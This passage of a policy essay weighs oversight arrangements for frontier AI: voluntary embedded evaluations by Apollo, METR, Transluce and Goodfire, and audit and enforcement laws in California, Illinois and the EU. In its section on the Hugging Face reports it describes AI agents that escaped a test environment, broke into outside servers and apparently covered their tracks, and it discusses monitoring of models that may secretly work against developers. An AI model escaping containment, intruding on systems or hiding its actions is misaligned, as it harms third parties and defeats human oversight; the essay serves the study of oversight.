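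Oversight bodies would also get far less practice than payment networks. The XRP Ledger settles payments in four or five seconds, so operators soon notice when it stops. A panel that rules on a few models a year might not discover that its procedure was broken until it needed an urgent decision. Its lists could go out of date between cases. Even on Stellar, 53 of the 62 validators did not change their slices during a month of observation. The panel should therefore review its lists on fixed dates and rehearse its procedure with invented cases, including some in which a member doesn't answer.

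A halt would usually be less harmful for the panel than for a payment network, where an hour without payments is serious. Delaying a release by a week does little harm if the model stays off the market in the meantime. But in an emergency, such as the theft of a model, a panel that can't act for a week may be too late to limit the damage.

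## Checking voluntary arrangements between AI companies and evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began promising outside evaluators a closer look at their work. The companies did not build these arrangements around quorums, so there are no lists to check with the B3 test. The technical results are still useful for deciding what to ask about these and any other oversight arrangements.

### Six questions

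1. Who decides? If L alone decides whether to release its model, the other members of the panel are only advisers.
2. Whose refusal blocks the decision? Anyone with a veto can also use it by staying silent.
3. What happens if there is no agreement? The parties that prefer that outcome gain from delay.
4. Who sees the evidence, and do they all see the same evidence? If they can't compare what they saw, a dishonest party can equivocate.
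5. Whose distrust does the design allow for? Rules that protect G against a lying lab may do nothing for a lab that fears leaks.
6. Which joint failure does it survive? An arrangement may cope with a dishonest lab but not with a dishonest lab and a compliant auditor.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research institute GovAI in September 2026, covers seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. Most of these concern what evaluators can find out and publish, so they expand on the fourth question posed earlier. Only escalation comes close to the first three. The emphasis is reasonable, since a vote is of little use to an evaluator who can't see the evidence, but it leaves open what anyone has to do about the findings.

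### Two pledges and an accord

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12 to do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). GovAI recommends that such assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that they have a clear way to escalate a concern.

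Access on that scale would largely answer the fourth question, but it wouldn't change the answers to the first three. An evaluator with an employee's access can read internal records but, like most employees, can't stop a release. The company can go ahead even if the evaluator objects.

The pledges address the public's distrust of the companies, because readers would no longer have to rely only on a company's own account of what happens inside it. However, the company chooses which evaluators to let in, and if it and those evaluators failed together, other outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

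On September 29, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* describes the accord as a voluntary pledge by the companies to regulate themselves on safety. Trump called it "morally binding".

Six rival companies signed the Accord, but each still makes the decisions about its own models. Google has no vote on what OpenAI releases, and nothing reported about the Accord would delay or stop a release if the other five companies objected. A company that distrusts its rivals therefore gets little from the Accord beyond their promises.

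OpenAI's promise under the Accord was also easier to keep than Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. An assessment can be independent without giving the assessors the access an employee has, so a programme could satisfy the Accord and still break the pledge. Mowshowitz points out that when OpenAI announced its assessors in November, it mentioned the Accord but not the pledge.

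### What the Hugging Face reports can vouch for

OpenAI had already let outsiders investigate one incident. In July 2026 a large group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported on the incident in August.

OpenAI could draw on its own records, systems and staff, while the outside team had three people, two from METR and one from Redwood. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had too much material to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote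 that the agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong or overconfident.

The accounts agree on the central fact that OpenAI's agents worked together to carry out the break-in. OpenAI had no reason to invent this, so readers could have believed it without METR's confirmation. Outside confirmation matters more for claims that suit the company, such as that nothing worse happened.

If a reader thinks that OpenAI might fail together with METR or with Redwood, but not with both, then METR and Redwood form a core set for that reader. But both depended heavily on the records OpenAI showed them, and if those records were incomplete, both could honestly vouch for an incomplete account. The reader might also doubt that METR and Redwood count as two parties, since their staff worked as one team and relied on the same analysis.

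The AI agents that did the analysis may also link METR to OpenAI. METR had free use of OpenAI's models during the inquiry. If METR used those models to help read OpenAI's logs, the inquiry would get the lowest grade for shared components on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, even if everyone involved was honest.

A third person reading the same logs would have added little. Hugging Face's records of its own servers would be a better check, because OpenAI does not control them. A company's records may also be incomplete, even if it hands over all of them. The cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security reported on October 1 that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites, according to The Straits Times.

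The August reports also cover only one incident. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". METR and Redwood could not have confirmed or refuted this allegation in their six days.

### Three dismissals and two accounts

An investigation like this depends on employees who can explain the records. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact with the two outside evaluators for the Hugging Face inquiry, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On October 1, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. They were Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

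Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives the accounts of two of the researchers, Korbak and Balesni. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked across companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. In an open letter, the three researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

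OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They declined to argue the individual cases in public. They also said OpenAI was still committed to bringing in outside assessors and was finalising the contracts.

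These statements could mean that the researchers shared secrets without permission, or that OpenAI punished them for giving outsiders information the outsiders needed. The public is in much the same position as G when L and A1 accused each other without proof. METR knows what Korbak told it but may not know what else OpenAI's investigation found.

Whichever account is true, evaluators get some of their evidence from people who can lose their jobs if they misjudge what they may say. The three warned in their letter that the dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, had made staff less willing to speak openly about safety.

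OpenAI also has secrets worth protecting, and an arrangement that did not address its fear of leaks would not last long. OpenAI could give its staff and its assessors the same written list of what staff may discuss. Employees could check the list before speaking, and assessors would know when someone withheld something it allowed.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations, each with its own task. Several tasks concern alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers).

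| Assessor | Task | Time and access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI must agree to the models, periods and questions |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
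| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test OpenAI's monitoring | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run; the scope of the monitoring test was still under discussion |
| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning and safety documents | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

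This is more than outside evaluators usually get. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, and notes that OpenAI started the programme voluntarily, but he concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. The assessors agree with at least part of this conclusion. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

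The published terms are almost entirely about access and publication. Transluce's terms give it no vote on a release, and accounts of the other three agreements mention neither a vote nor any release that has to wait for a report. In practice, the default is release. By December, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-6.2 Astra, and *AI #197* already included Mowshowitz's opinion of it. Transluce had planned to start only at the beginning of that month, and Apollo's final report had no date.

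The rules on disputes also leave OpenAI in charge. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The process offers no appeal to anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation, so a reader who distrusts both has to rely on what Transluce can publish.

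### What the assessors can publish

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions. It takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Apollo has similar terms. OpenAI may redact evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

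These terms make some refusals visible. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI approved or declined, similar to the register of requests suggested for the panel. Readers can then see how many requests OpenAI declined, even if every refused document stays secret. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

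But an assessor can ask only for what it knows about. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots. By her reading, only two of the four assessors can really talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about OpenAI probably wouldn't want it involved.

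OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That answers part of the criticism, but OpenAI would still know which employees were talking to assessors, shortly after three of their colleagues lost their jobs over the handling of sensitive information.

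### Four assessors are not four signatures

A reader might expect reports from four assessors to support one another. Suppose the reader thinks that OpenAI could fail together with any one assessor, but not with two. Then any two assessors form a core set, but OpenAI and a single assessor do not.

Transluce examines the alignment tests, Goodfire the models' internal workings and Apollo the possibility of subversion. For most claims, the reader will therefore have only OpenAI and one assessor to rely on. If Transluce overlooked a weak test, Apollo might never see it. Dividing the work this way lets the assessors examine more, but leaves fewer people able to contradict any particular report.

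Apollo's and METR's work overlaps the most. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI has offered Apollo access to that run too. Both will also look at whether the company could detect bad behaviour. If they separately reached the same findings on the run, that would be strong evidence, but neither would find a problem that occurred only in some other run.

Goodfire may be the least useful check on OpenAI. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but a cautious reader could still list the two as a fail-prone set.

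The assessors also have no obvious way to tell whether OpenAI has told them all the same thing. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each of them. Different access is sensible when the tasks differ, but it makes inconsistent accounts from OpenAI harder to catch, and confidentiality rules might prevent METR and Apollo from comparing the records they received. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete report, so it could compare the evidence if it also received the other assessors' complete reports. This would not reassure a reader who thinks the committee might fail together with OpenAI's management.

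OpenAI could address equivocation with little effort by sending all four assessors digital fingerprints of the records it provides, including records that only one of them may open. Apollo and METR could then check that they hold the same version of a record without showing each other its contents, so OpenAI could not give them different versions unnoticed. The fingerprints would not show whether the records were true or complete.

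### Apollo's dispute over its scope

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the promised access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, Meinke wrote that OpenAI had reduced the audit's scope to part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that Apollo could not credibly judge OpenAI's systems on that basis. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

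Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the evaluators' access, which was only initial. He said they had access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke was trying to influence decisions while talks continued.

Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell what access it would deny. Both accounts may be true. OpenAI may have offered one training run as a first step, while Apollo understood the agreement to cover far more. The terms made such a dispute likely because they limit access to models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) explains. OpenAI may also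 withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and Apollo can't easily check those grounds without seeing the material.

Apollo and OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing a dated list of requests and answers, without revealing what the records contain. The list would also let outsiders tell a refusal from a slow reply, which they otherwise can't do when neither side has a deadline.

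The dispute became public because Apollo complained while it still needed OpenAI's cooperation. An evaluator with more to lose might have accepted the narrower scope and written a shorter report. Meinke's complaint is some evidence that Apollo is not under OpenAI's control, but it doesn't prove that he described the access correctly.

### The case for advice without a veto

In all these arrangements, the company makes the decision and outsiders supply information. None produces a joint decision in the sense used for the five-party panel, because no outsider has to sign. The arrangements still have some value, and there are good reasons not to give today's assessors a veto.

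The best reason not to give outside evaluators a veto is that they see too little. Six people who study one training run for four months may discover something alarming, but they can't certify that everything else is fine. If a release needed Apollo's approval and Apollo's report was inconclusive, the panel's old problem would return. Treating the report as a refusal would let OpenAI's limits on access block its own model. That might encourage OpenAI to widen access, but it would also block safe models for reasons unrelated to safety. Treating the report as approval would make the veto pointless. Evaluators who only advise avoid this problem because they can report that the question is open.

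Giving assessors a veto would also change which ones companies invite. OpenAI chose its four assessors voluntarily and could stop inviting any that might block a product worth billions. Those that remained would face stronger pressure to approve. Assessors who only advise face some of that pressure too, but OpenAI has less reason to exclude them because they can embarrass it but can't block a product.

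The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessors can test whether a safety conclusion holds up under a different method, and can add expertise or capacity that a developer lacks. Such advice helps even when the developer is honest, because it can catch mistakes that no voting rule prevents.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example from the release of gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harmful purposes. The experiments needed resources that few outsiders have, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outside assessors to review the method and results. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others.

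That is OpenAI's own account, and OpenAI says in the same post that it reviews and approves assessors' publications. Still, it is useful for an adviser to insist that the company answer each recommendation. In the illustration, L could keep the final decision but would have to publish a reply to every objection from A2 before releasing the model. The rule works only if A2 can publish its objections without L's permission, or at least disclose that L removed one.

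Companies sometimes stop a release without an outside veto. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the company judged the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. Outsiders can observe such a cancellation, but they can't count the times a company saw similar warnings and released the model anyway.

In 2027, Transluce intends to study how OpenAI uses the results of its safety tests to decide whether a model is ready for the public, Infobae reports. The study would need records of what OpenAI's decision-makers knew before each release, including releases that went ahead despite a warning. OpenAI has not yet settled the terms of the follow-up work, and under the pilot's rules it could refuse to provide those records without breaking any promise.

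## Checking audit and enforcement laws

Transluce needs records from OpenAI for next year's study and cannot force OpenAI to provide them, but a legislature could. California, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on AI oversight, and the six questions about the voluntary arrangements also apply to these laws. The table answers the questions briefly, including for duties in Illinois that begin in 2028.

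| Question | California | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release? | The company | The company | The company, unless the Commission steps in |
| Whose refusal blocks it? | Nobody's | Nobody's | The Commission's |
| What happens without agreement? | Release | Release | Release |
| Who sees the evidence? | The company receives any audit report | The company and auditor see the full report; the state and public get a redacted one | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model |
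| Whose distrust does it allow for? | The public's, towards auditors | The public's, towards companies | The Commission's, towards companies |
| Which joint failure can it survive? | None, unless somebody reports it | Company and auditor, if an employee reports them | Company and its own evaluator, because the Commission can appoint another |

### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

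California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes the largest AI companies publish safety frameworks. According to the Governor of California (2025), it also gives companies and the public a way to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. But SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, the obvious way to check those claims.

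Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that prepare for audits without requiring any. Under the first, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency designates "independent verification organizations" and can suspend one for a conflict of interest or a misleading report. A company chooses its verifier and may pay it at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. The law does not require anyone to hire a verifier to develop or sell a model, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

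SB 813 attaches no consequence to a failed audit. An early draft would have let certifiers withdraw a model's certificate and given companies with a certificate a defence against lawsuits over harm. The final law only lets courts take an audit into account. That makes passing an audit less valuable, but it also means a lenient certifier can't shield a company from the liability that the insurance proposals depend on.

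The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may audit an AI company's compliance with state law without registering. An auditor may not check its own work or have a relationship with the company that would impair its independence. It also can't assign anyone to the audit who worked for the company on the same matter in the previous 12 months. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job there for 12 months afterward.

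Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the company a report that must list any deficiencies, suggest remedies and describe gaps in the auditor's access. The law does not require anyone to send the report to the state or publish it, so the agency may learn of a bad audit only if somebody complains. The agency can then remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. The law is less strict with a company that ignores a careful auditor's report.

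### What Newsom's experts recommended

Newsom brought the deadlines forward in a September executive order. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by December 2027. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that in the order Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the largest companies should have to host a designated verifier on site.

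Newsom released the group's recommendations on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The recommendations listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* do not require embedded evaluators, but testing during training would require much of the access that an embedded evaluator has.

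Two of the proposals would change the answers in the table. The state could order an emergency shutdown, which would give a public authority the power to stop a model in California for the first time. The experts also want the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. METR takes no fees from the labs, so a ban on payments would not remove this pressure. Assigning auditors would weaken it, because a company could no longer choose a friendlier one.

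The proposals are not yet law, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on December 7.

### Illinois requires an audit every year

In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that resembles those of California and New York but adds an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits, beginning in 2028, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

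Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the company picks the auditor and decides whether to rehire it the next year, so repeat fees could still tempt an auditor to hide a fault, as they tempted A1.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own safety framework. The framework must cover matters such as dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and internal use of models, but the company sets the thresholds. A company with a weak framework can therefore pass the audit with a dangerous model. Since the state can seek a penalty if a company breaks its framework, companies also have a reason to promise little. Publishing the frameworks offers some protection, because critics can compare them and a company has to justify any material change within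 30 days.

If the auditor finds a serious departure from the rules, it describes the departure and may recommend improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act does not require the company to adopt the recommendations or stop selling the model in the meantime. Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. If the Attorney General does not sue, the company faces no penalty for what the auditor found.

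These penalties are small for companies of this size. A company that skipped its first audit could be fined at most $1 million for that violation, while Brundage and colleagues estimated that the most thorough audits would cost several million dollars a year. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

The state also sees less than the auditor. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the company may forbid it to copy them or take notes. If the Attorney General asks for the audit report, the company can redact trade secrets and security information. In the illustration, if G fears that L and A1 will fail together, G can't treat the report as independent confirmation, because only L and A1 have seen all of it.

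Employees could be another source of information for G. The Act protects staff who manage serious risks if they report a danger to the emergency agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to the auditor. An employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, who lost his job in a dispute over what he told an outside evaluator, would have to look for protection in another law.

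People who work on these audits disagree about how much compulsion helps. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing models for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment. His objection applies particularly to Illinois, where the minimum depends partly on a document the company writes itself.

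### The European Commission can withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority much more power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, those that can perform many different tasks. It acts through its AI Office and can use several powers:

- It can demand documents and information from the company (Article 91).
- It can evaluate a model if the documents do not settle whether the company has complied, or to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. It may appoint independent experts to do this and ask for access to the model, including its source code (Article 92).
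- It can require the company to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (Article 93).
- It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

A company that refuses access for an evaluation can also be fined, up to €300 million if its turnover is €10 billion. OpenAI, by contrast, can turn down a request from one of its voluntary assessors and risk only criticism.

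A scientific panel of independent experts, chosen by the Commission, can warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union (Article 90). The Commission decides whether to act on the warning. Before evaluating a model, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but the Board has no veto. The panel and the Board are therefore advisers, like A2 when L keeps the final decision. The Commission could strengthen the panel's position by publishing its reasons whenever it declines to act on a warning.

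The Commission's experts are separate from the external evaluators that companies hire. A voluntary code of practice calls for qualified outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, with some exceptions, but companies choose the evaluators. If the Commission suspects that a company and its evaluator have both failed, it can send its own experts. Companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the model can stay on sale while the Commission gathers evidence.

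By December the enforcement powers were only four months old. An evaluation begun in August would have needed time for requests, replies and consultation before it could lead to a withdrawal, so for now the text of the Act is a better guide to these powers than the record of their use.

### Testing a lab, an auditor and an authority

The laws don't require anyone to write down a trust assumption, so the table uses plausible but hypothetical ones. L is the lab, A is the auditor or evaluator, and G is the public authority. For Illinois, G is the emergency agency and the Attorney General together.

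| Law | L's list | A's list | G's list | Sets that cover everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, if L hires a verifier | {A}, {G} | {L} | {L, A} | {G} and {L, A} |
| Illinois, if the independence rules work | {A}, {G} | {L} | {L}, {A} | {G}, {L} and {A} |
| EU, if the Commission appoints A | {A, G} | {L} | {L} | {A, G} and {L} |

In the California case, G lists L and A together because L chooses and pays A. In the Illinois case, suppose the ban on financial interests persuades G that either L or A could fail, but not both together. The lists still fail the B3 test, because L and G suspect each other and both suspect A. In the EU case, L fears that A will say whatever the Commission wants, because the Commission appointed it.

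With a second auditor, the Illinois lists would pass if all four parties believed that any one of the others could fail, but no two together, because four parties can tolerate one faulty member. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. In California, a second auditor would not help if L hired that one too, because G could add it to {L, A}.

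Having California choose the auditor is not enough either, because L might then suspect A and G together, as in the EU example, and the lists would fail again. Paying evaluators from a common pool, which Anthropic has also endorsed, could weaken A's ties to both L and G, especially if neither L nor G could choose the evaluator alone.

A company can challenge a withdrawal or a fine before the EU's courts, so a court can serve as a third party between L and the Commission. If L and the Commission don't both suspect the court, and neither thinks the court would fail together with the other side, the group passes with the court added. But the court reviews whether the Commission acted lawfully and wouldn't normally repeat the safety tests.

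### Relying on one public body

The laws work without passing the B3 test because they do not require the parties to decide together. L decides whether to release its model, and in Europe the Commission decides whether to withdraw it. Consistent broadcast is then enough, and the Commission can achieve it by publishing its decision.

In exchange, everyone depends on the body that makes the final decision. If all the parties remove G from their lists, the B3 test always passes, because G is then outside every set. But the law can make L obey G without giving L any reason to believe G is honest or competent, so L's list would record its legal position while its suspicions stayed the same.

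A single decision-maker also lacks the protection against error that a majority vote provides. With the invented 10% error rate used earlier, a majority of five approved 0.86% of dangerous models. One authority deciding alone would approve 10% of them and block 10% of safe ones. Consulting several independent advisers could reduce its errors, but it would be free to ignore them.

Courts can correct some of these mistakes, but delay favours the company in Illinois and the authority in the EU. In Illinois, the Attorney General has to win in court before the company pays a penalty, and the company can keep selling its model during the case. In the EU, a legal challenge does not automatically suspend the Commission's order, so the model stays off the market unless a court grants interim relief.

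Under all of these laws, the company benefits if the enforcer does not act. The model stays on sale if the Commission never opens an evaluation or the Attorney General never sues. A final decision-maker can settle a dispute only if it takes up the case.

### When several authorities oversee one model

No single body has final authority over a model that L sells in California, Illinois and the EU. The American laws are at least similar to one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes those of California, New York and Illinois as substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard, while Levi and colleagues call them a patchwork. Differences between the laws matter less when one rule is merely stricter than another. For example, Illinois requires companies to report a critical incident within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so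 a company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

Conflicting findings are harder to deal with. Suppose L's auditor in Illinois finds that L followed its framework, but the Commission's experts find a serious systemic risk in the same model, and the Commission orders L to withdraw it. Both findings could be right, because a model can pose such a risk even if L followed its framework. L could keep the service running in Illinois and block it in Europe, unless it had already published the model's parameters.

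Orders that affect the same computers could be impossible to obey together. For example, if California adopted the proposed shutdown power, it could order L to switch off a model completely just as the Commission demanded access to it for an evaluation. L could obey both only if California allowed it to keep a sealed copy running for the Commission's experts. The two authorities would have to negotiate that exception during an emergency, because neither could impose it on the other.

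Some rules reduce duplicate paperwork. Illinois can designate a federal law with equivalent reporting and audit duties, and a company could then comply with the state's Act by following the federal one. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress that would require testing, might qualify if it passed with strong enough audit rules. SB 813 requires California's agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept reports written for similar requirements, where practicable. BSA, a software industry group, still objected that California could diverge from international standards. Congress could also override the state laws, but not EU law.

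None of these rules determines which authority prevails when two reach opposite conclusions. Sharing audits can also make it more likely that both miss a dangerous model. Suppose, with invented figures, that either California or the Commission could halt a model, and each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging it. Both would miss a dangerous model 1% of the time, and at least one would halt a safe model 19% of the time. If both always repeated the errors of a shared audit that was wrong 10% of the time, they would miss 10% of dangerous models and halt 10% of safe ones. A shared audit saves money and prevents some halts of safe models, but it removes most of the benefit of a second authority.

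Authorities also need to know whether a company has given them all the same account. Illinois officials may pass incident reports to the state's legislature and governor, other appropriate state agencies and the federal government. The Act does not mention foreign authorities. If L gave Illinois and the Commission different accounts of the same incident, the two authorities might not find out. They could guard against this by exchanging digital fingerprints of the reports, as OpenAI's assessors could do with its records.

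The authorities may distrust each other even when they have the same evidence. Suppose the Commission fears that California would protect a local company, so it lists {L, A1, California}, where A1 is the auditor L pays. Suppose also that California fears the Commission would favour European competitors, so it lists {Commission, A2}, where A2 is the expert the Commission appointed. Together, these sets contain all five parties, so the lists fail the B3 test and leave no way to guarantee a single decision. The two authorities would need an intermediary.

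### A joint statement from nearly 30 countries

An international effort could eventually provide such a party. Jefferson Public Radio reports, citing Finland's foreign ministry, that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest companies to follow guidelines like those in the statement.

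Such a coalition could discourage a company from refusing access, since the company would risk its standing in many markets at once. But while the countries have agreed that evaluations are needed, they have not agreed to accept one another's decisions. The reported account describes no common authority and no rule for what happens if France wants to halt a model that Canada would allow. O'Shaughnessy also expects an international framework to be very hard to create until the United States has its own.

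The countries could start by sharing evidence and leave the decisions to each government. For example, they could jointly fund a testing institute, X, which would send the same signed results to the Commission, California and every other participating authority. The authorities would need to trust X, or a core set that included it, only for facts such as a test score. They could still disagree about whether the score made the model safe enough to sell, but a company could no longer win approval by showing each one a different result.
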